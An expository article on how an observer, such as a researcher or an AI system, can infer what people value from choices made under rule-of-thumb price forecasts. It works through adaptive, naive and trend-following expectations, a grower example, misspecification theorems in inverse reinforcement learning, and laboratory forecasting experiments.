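# Inferring what people want and believe when they forecast by rules of thumb

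## What the observer infers, and where expectations enter

A person's choices are evidence of what they want. Economists use planting records to estimate how strongly farmers respond to prices, psychologists study how onlookers guess a stranger's goals, and AI researchers build systems that learn what people value by watching them act. In each case, an *observer* (the researcher or the AI system) draws conclusions about a *demonstrator* (the person whose choices are recorded).

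Preferences are hard to infer from choices because choices also depend on expectations. A farmer who plants very little may hate the work, or may expect the price to collapse by harvest. Most methods assume that the expectations of the person being observed are correct, and infer preferences from choices on that basis. But people who forecast prices in laboratory markets often follow simple rules, such as extending the latest trend. To learn what such people value, an observer also has to work out how they forecast.

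### Reasoning backwards from a choice

A woman walking down a street suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. Onlookers will guess that she forgot something or changed her mind about where to go. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses this scene to introduce its account of how people make such guesses. In inverse planning, the observer works backward from actions to the goals and beliefs that would have led to them. When the aim is to recover a *reward function*, a numerical description of what the observed person values, computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. Economists have a closely related approach, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both.

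The observer needs a model of how wants turn into choices. The usual one is *noisily rational choice*, also called Boltzmann-rational choice, in which better options are more likely but never certain:

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a')\big)}$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, and $R$ the reward function. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the demonstrator expects from taking action $a$ now and continuing from there. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of taking the best action approaches 1. If one of two options is worth 1 unit more than the other, a demonstrator with $\beta=1$ picks it about 73% of the time, and one with $\beta=3$ about 95%.

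Bayes' rule then turns the model around:

$$P(R\mid \text{choices})\;\propto\;P(R)\,\prod_t P(a_t\mid s_t,R)$$

The left side is the *posterior*, the probability of each candidate reward function once the observer has seen the choices. To get it, the observer multiplies the *prior* $P(R)$, how plausible the candidate was beforehand, by the probability that the candidate gives to each choice. Nobody can calculate the result exactly outside a few special cases, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so in practice software approximates it.

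Baker and colleagues tested the idea with short animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, and in some versions it had a gap that shortened the route to goal B. When the dot went round the wall despite the gap, viewers gave B a lower probability than when the wall was solid, and so did the inverse planning model.

That inference is sensible, but it assumes the dot knew about the gap. If the dot had missed it, the detour would not have been evidence against B. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that their models set the agent's beliefs equal to the true environment, and they left the general case to later work. This simplification is fair for a maze seen from above, but it is much harder to justify when the demonstrator must know next year's price.

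### The slot that holds the demonstrator's expectations

The choice formula seems to contain no beliefs. They are inside $Q$, and writing $Q$ out in full brings them into view:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, $V(s')$ is the value of continuing from there, and $\gamma$ is the weight on the future relative to the present. $\hat T$ is the demonstrator's own model of what happens next, so the formula averages over futures using the probabilities the demonstrator assigns to them, which may differ from their actual probabilities.

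Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, point out that earlier work assumed a person's beliefs about the dynamics of the world, $\hat T$, matched the true dynamics, and then fitted $R$. Any error in that assumption ends up in the estimate of $R$. They note that people's intuitions about flying objects resemble the Aristotelian theory of impetus more than Newton's laws, and that a driver who skids on ice may have steered well for the road they imagined. Such actions look poor under the true dynamics but close to optimal under $\hat T$.

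Adjusting $\beta$ to treat every odd choice as noise doesn't work well, because the noise in the formula is a fresh draw at each choice, while a wrong model pushes choices the same way whenever the same circumstances recur. The noise doesn't represent learning either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) states that Boltzmann rationality describes an inability to optimise, and that a model of a learner needs a separate assumption about how the learner's estimates change. That paper assumes that the estimates of reward converge on the truth, but someone who forecasts by a fixed rule of thumb may never converge on anything.

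The honest alternative is to treat the beliefs as unknown too, and to infer them jointly with the reward function:

$$P(R,\hat T\mid \text{choices})\;\propto\;P(R)\,P(\hat T)\,\prod_t P(a_t\mid s_t,R,\hat T)$$

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a version of this for goals and a whole history of beliefs. Its formula includes a term for how each new belief arises from the state of the world. In their own application, the researchers assume that beliefs match the truth, so the term drops out. A forecasting rule is one way to specify that term.

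### Four kinds of expectation

Let $p_t$ be the price of a crop in season $t$, and $p^e_t$ a grower's forecast of that price before the season. Suppose the price was 100 two seasons ago and 120 last season, and the grower had forecast 100 for last season. Suppose prices in this market actually scatter around 100, with each season independent of the one before. The four kinds of expectation that matter most here give four different forecasts.

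| Expectation | Forecast for season $t$ | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | $p^e_t=\mathbb{E}[p_t\mid \text{information up to } t-1]$ | 100 |
| Adaptive, with $\phi=0.5$ | $p^e_t=p^e_{t-1}+\phi\,(p_{t-1}-p^e_{t-1})$ | 110 |
| Naive | $p^e_t=p_{t-1}$ | 120 |
| Trend-following, with $g=0.5$ | $p^e_t=p_{t-1}+g\,(p_{t-1}-p_{t-2})$ | 130 |

A grower with *rational expectations* forecasts the price's true expected value given the available information. One with *naive expectations* forecasts that the next price will equal the last one. With *adaptive expectations*, the grower moves the old forecast a fixed fraction $\phi$ of the way toward the last price. The forecast is then a weighted average of all past prices, with weights that shrink geometrically (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on when $\phi=0.5$). With *trend-following expectations*, the grower adds a multiple $g$ of the last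 change to the last price. Setting $\phi=1$ or $g=0$ gives the naive forecast, and a negative $g$ means the grower expects the last change to partly reverse.

Naive, adaptive and trend-following expectations are procedures a grower could carry out with a list of past prices, whereas "rational" describes how a forecast relates to the market. The same forecast can therefore be rational in one market and foolish in another. If each season's price were last season's price plus an unpredictable shock, the rational forecast in the example would be 120, the same as the naive one. An observer who finds a grower repeating the last price has learned the grower's procedure, but would also need to know how prices behave to tell whether the grower is making a mistake.

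### Where the four came from

Naive expectations are the oldest kind in formal economics. In 1930 Henry Schultz, Jan Tinbergen and Umberto Ricci each published a model of a market in which producers set output by the last price (Poitras 2023, *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*). A high price leads to a large crop, which brings a low price, which leads to a small crop. This is called the cobweb model because the path looks like a cobweb on a supply-and-demand diagram. Richard Goodwin added the trend term in 1947.

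Phillip Cagan introduced adaptive expectations in 1956, in a study of how people's demand for money falls when they expect hyperinflation. Nerlove (1958) applied the rule to farm markets in *Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena*, estimating the model for cotton, wheat and corn with data from 1909 to 1932. This was already a version of the observer's task, because Nerlove assumed a rule for what price growers expect and then estimated how strongly they respond to that price.

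As early as 1961, Edwin Mills objected, in a passage quoted by Poitras, that it was implausible for an otherwise rational decision-maker to keep forecasting in a way that experience contradicts "in a mechanical and easily perceived fashion". For example, if the price rises by 10 every season, an adaptive forecaster with $\phi=0.5$ ends up forecasting 20 too low every season for as long as the rise lasts. The forecaster would presumably notice such a regular error.

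Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, built on the same intuition by proposing that firms' expectations are, on the whole, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. If the theory forecast much better than the firms did, someone who knew it could profit by speculating, running a firm or selling forecasts until the firms' forecasts caught up. The claim is more modest than its reputation, since Muth did not say that business people do the theorist's calculations, all agree or are never wrong. His evidence was also about averages. Surveys had found that farmers' average forecast was considerably more accurate than simple extrapolation, even though individual farmers differed a good deal.

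Muth also showed that the adaptive rule can be rational. When every shock to supply is permanent, the best available forecast is exactly a geometrically weighted average of past prices, with a value of $\phi$ that depends on the slopes of supply and demand. In such a market, an observer could not distinguish a rule-follower with the right $\phi$ from someone who forecasts optimally, even with unlimited forecast data.

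Rational expectations became the most influential model of expectations in economics. For an observer, though, the most useful part of Muth's paper may be a passing remark about statistics. If a researcher uses the wrong variable as the expectation, the estimated response to it is likely to be "seriously biased towards zero". Even the right rule does not always give an accurate estimate. QuantEcon's *Demand for Money during Hyperinflations under Rational Expectations* explains that Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace later studied the special case in which Cagan's adaptive forecasts are also rational. They found that Cagan's estimate of how money demand responds to expected inflation was not statistically consistent, which means that more data would not have brought it to the true value.

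### A wrong fact and a wrong rule

Research on inferring preferences from people with mistaken beliefs has mostly dealt with mistakes about facts. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe someone who walks a roundabout route past several restaurants and ends up at a vegetarian café. One of the restaurants, a noodle shop, is closed, and the walker may or may not know this. Perhaps the walker was avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the direct route, or perhaps the walker wanted noodles and found the door locked. The paper's model infers tastes and beliefs together and links the two. If the walker firmly believed that the noodle shop was open, the route suggests a strong liking for noodles. If not, the route gives no evidence either way.

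The belief in this story concerns one fact, and seeing the locked door corrects it. Reddy and colleagues study a more persistent kind of mistake, about how a machine responds to its controls, but they too assume that the belief stays the same throughout.

A forecasting rule, by contrast, turns each new price into a new forecast, so seeing the outcome does not correct the error. In the market where prices scatter around 100, a naive grower expects 20 too much after a price of 120 and 20 too little after a price of 80. These errors average out to zero over many seasons, so an observer who checked only whether the grower was too optimistic or too pessimistic overall would find no fault. The observer can detect the errors by comparing them with recent prices, because each error depends on the price just before it.

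Noise in the choice formula cannot account for forecast errors that follow recent history, and the observer can easily mistake them for a preference that changes with that history. But a forecasting rule also leaves the observer less to infer. If the demonstrator could believe anything in any season, each season would add a separate unknown, whereas under the adaptive rule the only unknowns are $\phi$ and a starting forecast, since the observer already has the prices. The starting forecast also soon stops mattering. With $\phi=0.5$, its weight after ten seasons is less than a thousandth.

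### The grower

A single example can carry the rest of the argument. Each season a grower decides how much to produce, $q$, before learning the price. Selling the crop brings in the price times $q$. The effort of growing it costs the grower $\frac{c}{2}q^2$, so that every extra unit is more of a burden than the last, and $c$ measures how much the grower dislikes effort. The grower therefore picks $q$ to maximise

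$$p^e q-\frac{c}{2}q^2$$

The best choice is the point where one more unit would bring in exactly as much as it costs in effort, $p^e=cq$, which gives

$$q=\frac{p^e}{c}$$

Only the average forecast appears in the answer. A grower who disliked risk would also care how uncertain the price was, which the example leaves out. In Muth's market, output is also settled before the price, and the slope of supply with respect to the expected price corresponds to $1/c$. If the grower is noisily rational, output follows a bell curve centered on $p^e/c$ that narrows as $\beta$ increases.

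In terms of the general formulas, $c$ is the unknown part of the reward function, and $p^e$ comes from the demonstrator's model of the future. The observer wants to infer $c$ and has a ledger that records prices and output but not $p^e$.

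## What goes wrong when correct expectations are assumed

Suppose the grower's true $c$ is 2, and the price has been 40 for years. Before planting, a new buyer promises to pay 60 from now on, and does. A grower with rational expectations would immediately forecast 60 and produce 30. The observer assumes that this grower forecast 60, and calculates $c$ by dividing 60 by the output in the ledger.

This grower, however, ignores announcements and forecasts from past prices. Since output is $p^e/c$, the observer's estimate is

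$$\hat c=\frac{60}{q}=c\cdot\frac{60}{p^e}$$

A forecast that is too low therefore makes the estimate too high, in the same proportion. The table shows two growers over the first four seasons at the new price. One uses the adaptive rule with $\phi=0.65$, and the other extends trends with $g=1.3$.

| Season at 60 | Adaptive forecast | Output | Inferred $c$ | Trend forecast | Output | Inferred $c$ |
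|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 3.00 | 40 | 20 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 53 | 26.5 | 2.26 | 86 | 43 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 57.55 | 28.8 | 2.09 | 60 | 30 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 59.14 | 29.6 | 2.03 | 60 | 30 | 2.00 |

Neither grower's taste for effort changes, but both appear to change if we assume their expectations are correct. The adaptive grower seems to dislike effort 50% more than they really do, and then to get used to it. The trend-follower seems to dislike effort strongly, then almost to enjoy it, and then to return to normal.

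The first row depends on the rise having been announced. If it had come as a surprise, nobody could have forecast 60, and an observer who considered what the grower could have known would enter 40 and get $c$ right. The later rows would hold without an announcement, as long as the grower could tell that the rise was permanent.

### Tastes that follow the price

If the price later falls from 60 back to 40 for good, the errors change direction. The adaptive grower now forecasts too high, and the inferred values of $c$ are 1.33, 1.70, 1.88 and 1.96. The trend-follower forecasts 60, then 14, then 40, so the inferred values are 1.33, 5.71 and 2.00. Averaging over a rise and a fall brings the estimate close to the true value for the adaptive grower (2.03 over the eight seasons) but not for the trend-follower (2.57 over six), because one very low forecast raises the estimate more than one very high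 forecast lowers it.

The errors also don't always fade. If the price rises by 10 every season, the adaptive forecast ends up about 15.4 below it and stays there. When the price reaches 100, the observer infers a $c$ of 2.36. More seasons of the same rise won't remove the error, though it shrinks as a share of the price.

In all these cases, the warning sign is an inferred taste that moves with recent price changes. This doesn't prove that people use a forecasting rule, because real tastes can also depend on past prices. A grower made richer by a price rise may want to work less, which also looks like a higher $c$. But the extra income lasts as long as the high price, whereas the adaptive grower's apparent dislike of effort fades within a few seasons even though the price stays at 60.

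These errors can mislead anyone who tries to help the grower. An adviser who inferred $c=3$ from the first season and knew that the price was 60 would recommend an output of 20, which is what the grower produced by mistake. At the true $c$, that output is worth 800 to the grower and the best output is worth 900. The advice is useless at first and harmful later, because by the third season the grower has corrected most of the mistake and produces 28.8 unaided, while an adviser who still relies on the first season's estimate continues to recommend 20.

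### Mistaken beliefs in real feedback

The grower is invented, but *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested whether mistaken beliefs leave such clear traces in what real people do. The randomised trial had 211 participants, most of them students at Arizona State University. Each participant helped plan routes for a cartoon elf who wanted a cookie at the far side of a grid full of holes. The goal was the same for everyone, but the researchers varied what participants believed about the ground.

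They did this by randomly assigning each participant to maps that showed either dry grass or ice, and then randomly giving each participant one of two texts. One text described the tiles as stable and the cliff edges as completely safe, and the other described slippery tiles that sloped towards the drop. Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge, and then gave three kinds of feedback that AI systems can learn from. They chose between two routes, dragged a proposed route into a better shape, and placed obstacles that forced the elf to replan. Participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from the result whether the ground was slippery.

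The researchers scored each person's feedback by how much closer it came to the best routes for slippery ground than to those for stable ground. Among people who had seen grass, the reassuring text lowered perceived danger by 1.33 standard deviations, and each standard deviation increase in perceived danger moved feedback 0.45 standard deviations towards the cautious routes. Multiplying the two shows that the text, through its effect on beliefs, shifted feedback 0.593 standard deviations towards the bolder routes (95% confidence interval 0.292 to 0.920). Among people who had seen ice, the shift was 0.327 (0.149 to 0.547). The researchers found no detectable difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching a system from comparisons to corrections would probably not avoid the problem.

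Measured beliefs account for only part of the text's effect. A direct effect of 0.475 remained on grass and 0.662 on ice, so beliefs carried a little over half of the total effect on grass and about a third on ice. One rating of one route may be a poor measure of what a person believes. Some participants may also have simply done what the text seemed to suggest, although Shaheen and colleagues tried to limit this by describing the ground without telling anyone which route to choose. They randomised the text but not the beliefs, so the estimated effect of beliefs on feedback depends on statistical controls.

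The trial also collected feedback without running a learning algorithm on it to measure how wrong the inferred reward would be. But if a person wrongly thinks the edge is dangerous and sends the elf the long way round, a system that has a correct map and assumes the person does too would infer that the person prefers the longer route.

### How far a small error can spread

The inferred preference can even be the reverse of the real one. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* proposes estimating beliefs and rewards together for this reason, and Shaheen and colleagues cite it as showing that a system that ignores biased beliefs can infer the opposite of what a person wants. The same thing can happen with the adaptive grower if the price alternates between 40 and 60, a pattern anyone could learn. The grower's forecasts always lag the price, so output settles at 27.4 when the price is 40 and 22.6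 when it is 60. To an observer who assumes correct forecasts, the grower seems to choose to produce less when the crop is worth more.

In that example the forecasts are badly wrong. It is harder to tell whether a slight error in the observer's model can also do great damage, which matters because no model of a person is ever exact. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved two theorems on this question, one discouraging and one encouraging. They measured the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when the two agree.

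The discouraging theorem covers any problem with continuous actions. However small a limit is placed on the divergence between the demonstrator and the observer's model, the observer can still get the demonstrator's reward badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In the proof, Hong and colleagues construct this demonstrator from the data. They start with the observer's model and pick a reward far from the one the observer would infer. They then suppose that a person with that reward is especially likely to take the actions in the dataset, and otherwise behaves as the model predicts. In their example, actions run from 0 to 1, and the data consist of a single action at 1. The observer reasonably infers that the demonstrator likes high numbers. But the demonstrator likes low numbers and is very strongly drawn to a tiny window around 1. The window can be arbitrarily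 narrow, so the two models agree almost everywhere, but the only observation falls inside it.

Nobody expects to meet such a person, as Hong and colleagues readily admit. Their encouraging theorem rules such people out with a condition on how the probability of an action depends on the reward. Write $\theta$ for the unknown number in the reward function. The logarithm of the probability of each action, plotted against $\theta$, must curve downwards everywhere, by at least some amount $\kappa$. The expected error then obeys

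$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{\kappa}\,D$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true value and $D$ is the divergence between the demonstrator and the observer's model, averaged over the situations the demonstrator gets into. If the curve is a single hill with steep enough sides, a slightly wrong model can't move its peak far. Roughly speaking, an action that loses its appeal as $\theta$ rises must not regain it later. This can fail in quite simple problems. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

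The noisily rational grower meets the condition if the observer can set an upper limit on $c$. With a limit of 4, the formula allows an error of up to about 2.8 in the adaptive grower's first season and about 0.08 in the fourth. The actual errors are 1.00 and 0.03. This bound on the error is loose, but it shrinks as the forecast approaches the truth.

For a demonstrator with false beliefs about what happens next, Hong and colleagues also bound $D$ itself:

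$$D\;\le\;\frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta$$

Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\Delta$ is the largest gap, over all situations and actions, between the demonstrator's probabilities and the observer's. The bound is proportional to $\Delta$, and in the paper's grid experiments, with five actions, a reward of 3 at the goal and $\gamma=0.98$, the multiplier is about 75,000. Even a gap of 0.01 then gives a bound of 750, which is too large to be informative.

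The simulations are better evidence. In the grid experiments, a simulated walker heads for a goal past lava, with a smaller prize at a stop along the way. The walker slips in an unintended direction 30% of the time but believes this happens less often, so it takes risks to reach the goal. An observer who assumes the walker's beliefs are correct overestimates how much it values the goal. Across three layouts, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with $D$. The result was similar in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, when the simulated pilot misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways.

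Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the observer's model came closer to how these people played, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. However, the researchers improved the model by mixing in a growing share of a policy trained to imitate the same ten people. A real observer doesn't already have a model of how people play to mix in, and may improve a model in one respect while making it worse in another.

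### A proof that no error is small enough

Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) seems to contradict all this. They prove that if the observer's model of what happens next differs at all from the one behind the demonstrator's behaviour, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be even roughly right. The theorem covers noisily rational choice and the other common models of behaviour.

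A small difference between the observer's forecast and a person's own can lead to a large error about what that person wants. Suppose a grower is deciding whether to plant a spare field, believes that wet and dry seasons are equally likely, and values planting at 5 in either. The observer knows that planting is worth 5 to the grower on average, but not how that value divides between wet and dry seasons, and puts the chance of a wet season at 51%. The observer might then conclude that the grower values planting at 985 in a wet season and −1,015 in a dry one, since these values also average 5 at the observer's odds. But at the even odds the grower believes in, they average −15, and a grower who held them would leave the field empty. Moving the two values further apart can make the error as large as one likes, while the disagreement about the weather stays at one percentage point.

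Choices reveal only an average over outcomes, weighted by the demonstrator's probabilities. An observer who uses other probabilities can infer a wrong reward function that still gives the right average under those probabilities. Skalse and Abate measure the error with a distance that compares how two reward functions rank possible courses of action. It is 0 when the rankings agree and 1 when the reward functions are exact opposites. If the observer uses the wrong transition probabilities, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions, and they describe 0.5 as very large. They also argue that the problem isn't limited to a few unusual reward functions, because every true reward function has some badly wrong counterpart that the observer could mistake for it.

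Misjudging how noisy the demonstrator is does much less harm than misjudging what the demonstrator expects. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who has the wrong noise setting, $\beta$, still ranks courses of action correctly, because the mistake only scales the inferred reward up or down.

The two sets of results are compatible because the observer considers different candidate reward functions in each. Skalse and Abate let the reward be any function of situation, action and outcome, so it can take the values 985 and −1,015. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, and in their experiments only one number is unknown. The grower example also has only one unknown, $c$, because the observer assumes that a unit of money is worth the same in every season. That assumption rules out shifting value between wet and dry seasons, and the error in $c$ shrinks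 smoothly to zero as the forecasts improve. Skalse and Abate show that ruling out candidates can't increase ambiguity.

They also point out that a unique best reward function is rare in practice, and they find the earlier paper's curvature condition opaque. They object to measuring error as the plain distance between reward functions, because a very weak preference and its exact opposite are close together by that measure. This last objection matters to anyone who means to act on the result. Hong and colleagues concede part of it. They note that some new environments would magnify even a small error in the reward, so they don't promise how well an AI system would perform with what it had learned.

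The encouraging theorem therefore helps an observer who already knows a good deal about the form of the demonstrator's preferences. In the grower's case, the observer must know that the formula is $p^eq-\frac{c}{2}q^2$, and can't fully confirm this from the ledger. If the grower also fears a ruinous year, the value of extra money to the grower depends on how the year turns out, and the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate describe returns. Some of that ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data.

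### When a bias reveals more

In the cases so far, rules of thumb have made it harder for an observer to infer what people want, but Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that they can also make it easier. The researchers simulated people with various biases by changing one part at a time of the equation that a perfect planner would use to value actions. Some simulated people were short-sighted, for example, and others overrated the chance of good outcomes. The researchers needed simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so they could not have checked their inferences against it.

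In small random decision problems with 64 candidate reward functions, every type of bias but one had some setting at which an observer who knew the bias learned more than from a perfectly rational person. Many other settings made inference worse. At their most favourable settings, the two most informative biases were optimism and a tendency to treat all possible outcomes as almost equally likely, both of which involve false beliefs about what would happen.

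The driving simulation shows why. A car has to merge into traffic, and the observer wants to know which of four reward settings the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars in much the same way under all four. One who plans only three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if the reward for speed is high enough, and merges otherwise. The observer gains 0.70 units of information from watching the short-sighted driver and 0.004 from watching the far-sighted one, where 1.39 would mean complete certainty. Chan and colleagues also prove that in some problems, rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while some biased behaviour reveals everything.

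A forecasting rule can help in the same way when the choice is all or nothing. Suppose the grower has one more field and will plant it only if the expected price is above 54. The price rises from 40 to 60 as before. A grower with rational expectations plants the field every season, so the observer learns only that the threshold is below 60. The adaptive grower forecasts 40, then 53, then 57.55, and first plants in the third season. An observer who knows the rule can conclude that the threshold lies between 53 and 57.55, because the grower left the field unplanted at the first forecast and planted it at the second.

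This inference only works if the observer allows for the bias. An observer who assumes correct forecasts sees the grower refuse 60 twice and then accept it, and must attribute the change to noise or to a change in what the grower wants. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could leave the observer worse off than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. An approximate model also works for the spare field. If the observer thinks that $\phi$ is 0.5 when it is really 0.65, they calculate forecasts of 40, 50 and 55, and place the threshold between 50 and 55. That range is slightly off, but it still contains 54. However, to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one,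 the observer generally needs a precise model of the bias, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models are hard to build.

### Good predictions from invented preferences

A model can become better at predicting a person's choices without becoming any better at identifying what the person wants. For this reason, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned in a 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, against relying on predictive accuracy to choose among models. Machine learning is good at improving accuracy on things that can be observed, such as actions, but preferences are never observed directly.

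The adaptive grower's four seasons at 60 can illustrate the point. An observer who assumes correct forecasts and a single fixed $c$ does best with $c=2.29$, which predicts an output of 26.2 every season and misses the steady climb. Suppose the observer keeps the assumption about forecasts but adds a new preference, a dislike of change that costs the grower $\frac{m}{2}(q_t-q_{t-1})^2$. A grower who looks only one season ahead would then choose

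$$q_t=\frac{60+m\,q_{t-1}}{c+m}$$

With $c=2$ and $m=1.08$, the formula gives 26.5, 28.8 and 29.6 for the second, third and fourth seasons, matching the ledger. It is wrong only for the first season, when it predicts 26.5 but the grower produced 20. This is a clear improvement in prediction, and even the value of $c$ is correct.

But the model is wrong that the grower dislikes change. The grower would have gone from 20 to 30 in one season if they had expected a price of 60. An assistant that trusted the model might spend money to spare the grower sudden changes, with no benefit to the grower. The model would also fail once the grower no longer had to forecast. If the buyer had signed a contract at a price of 60 before the first planting, the model would still have predicted an output of 26.5, but the grower would have produced 30.

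## Choosing candidate rules from forecasting experiments

An observer who stops assuming that forecasts are correct must assume some other forecasting rule, and there are far too many to choose from. *The heterogeneous expectations hypothesis* (Hommes, 2011) calls this the "wilderness" of bounded rationality, a phrase borrowed from the economist Christopher Sims. An observer free to choose any rule could support almost any conclusion about the grower, because if one rule gives an implausibly high $c$, another will give a lower one. The candidate rules should therefore come from evidence other than the ledger. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people write down their forecasts and earn money for being right.

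### A market in which people only forecast

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2005), in *Coordination of Expectations in Asset Pricing Experiments*, set up 14 small laboratory markets of a kind that economists call a *learning-to-forecast experiment*. Each market had six participants, who played advisers to large pension funds and forecast the price of a risky asset for 50 periods. A computer did the trading. It worked out how much of the asset a fund with each forecast should buy or sell, and then found the price at which the trades balanced. In the simplest version, that price was

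$$p_t=\frac{1}{1+r}\big(\bar p^{\,e}_{t+1}+\bar y+\varepsilon_t\big)$$

Here $\bar p^{\,e}_{t+1}$ is the average of the six forecasts, $r$ is an interest rate of 5%, $\bar y$ is the average dividend, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a small random shock. With an average dividend of 3, if everyone forecasts 60, the price is $(60+3)/1.05=60$ and the forecast comes true. Economists call this price the asset's fundamental value, which equals the average dividend divided by the interest rate. It was 60 in eleven of the markets and 40 in the other three, where the average dividend was 2. But if everyone mistakenly forecasts 70, the price is 69.5, so the forecast is still nearly right. In ten of the markets the researchers added computer traders that always forecast the fundamental value, which pulled the price gently towards that value.

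Because today's price depends on what people expect for tomorrow, participants had to forecast two periods ahead. At the start of period 10, for example, they had seen prices up to period 9, and they forecast the price for period 11. They also saw their own past forecasts, and they knew the interest rate and the average dividend, so they could have calculated the fundamental value. They didn't know the price equation or the other participants' forecasts.

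Anufriev and Hommes (2012) report in *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments* that a forecast earned $1-(\text{error}/7)^2$ points, or nothing if it missed by 7 or more, and that each point was worth 50 euro cents. A perfect forecast therefore earned 50 cents, and one that missed by 3.5 earned 37.5 cents.

In an ordinary market experiment, people trade as well as forecast, and researchers often see only the trades. They then face the same ambiguity as the grower's observer, and people may also have miscalculated the best trade. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, the computer makes the best trade for each forecast, so neither tastes nor trading mistakes can affect the data. As Hommes points out, the researcher can then test a theory of expectations without also testing a theory of how people trade.

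The participants did not learn to forecast the fundamental value. In seven markets with identical rules, some prices moved slowly towards 60, some kept swinging around it, and some swung widely at first and then settled. But within each market, the six participants' forecasts were soon close together, even though they couldn't communicate.

### The rules that fitted individuals

To find out how each person forecast, the researchers left out the first ten periods, when people were still getting used to the task, and fitted a formula to the remaining 40:

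$$p^e_{t+1}=a+b\,p_{t-1}+g\,(p_{t-1}-p_{t-2})+d\,p^e_t$$

Anufriev and Hommes call this a first-order rule. It uses only the last price, the last price change and the person's own last forecast. The numbers $a$, $b$, $g$ and $d$ differ from person to person. The simple rules from the grower's market are special cases. Setting $b=1$ and the rest to zero gives naive expectations, and adding a positive $g$ gives trend-following. The rule is adaptive when $b=\phi$, $d=1-\phi$ and the rest are zero.

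The formula described 63 of the 84 participants but didn't capture how the other quarter made their forecasts. Where it did fit, it typically accounted for more than 80% of the variation in a person's forecasts (an $R^2$ above 0.80). This slightly overstates the formula's success, because when a price drifts slowly, any forecast that stays near the last price will follow it, so several different rules would score well. The fit is good evidence that people forecast from recent prices, but weaker evidence about exactly how they did it.

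Adaptive rules were common where prices settled. In the two markets that converged most smoothly, five of the 12 participants had adaptive rules, and four others used only the last price, with a coefficient below 1. Three had a $\phi$ that the researchers couldn't distinguish from 1, the naive case. Where prices swung, people more often followed trends, with estimates of $g$ from 0.4 to 1.3. After a rise from 60 to 65, a person with $g=0.4$ forecasts 67 and one with $g=1.3$ forecasts 71.5. Some participants also changed rules partway through a session, so a single set of estimates for them averages over different rules.

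Four of the 12 participants in two of the swinging markets used something very close to an *anchor-and-adjustment rule*:

$$p^e_{t+1}=\tfrac12\,(p^f+p_{t-1})+(p_{t-1}-p_{t-2})$$

The forecaster starts from an anchor halfway between the fundamental value $p^f$ and the last price, then adds the whole of the last price change. Because participants were not told the fundamental value, Anufriev and Hommes also use a version that replaces it with the average of all past prices.

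In the grower's market, where prices scatter around 100 and the last two were 100 and 120, the anchor is 110 and the last change is 20. The forecast is 130, the same as a trend-follower's with $g=0.5$. But if the next price is 120 again, the anchor-and-adjustment forecast drops to 110, while the trend-follower's is 120. A person who uses the anchor-and-adjustment rule follows a trend while it lasts but expects the price to turn back once it stops. An observer who had seen the grower only during a rise might not be able to tell the two rules apart.

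### Forecasting a series nobody can influence

In these asset markets, people who follow trends also help to create them, so extrapolation isn't necessarily a mistake. To measure mistakes, a researcher needs a series that forecasts can't affect and for which the right forecast is known. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, used computer-generated series of this kind:

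$$x_{t+1}=\rho\,x_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The series varies around zero, and the persistence $\rho$ is the share of today's value $x_t$ that carries over to the next round on average. At $\rho=0$ each value is independent of the last, and at $\rho=1$ the series wanders with no tendency to return to zero. The rational forecast of the next value is $\rho x_t$.

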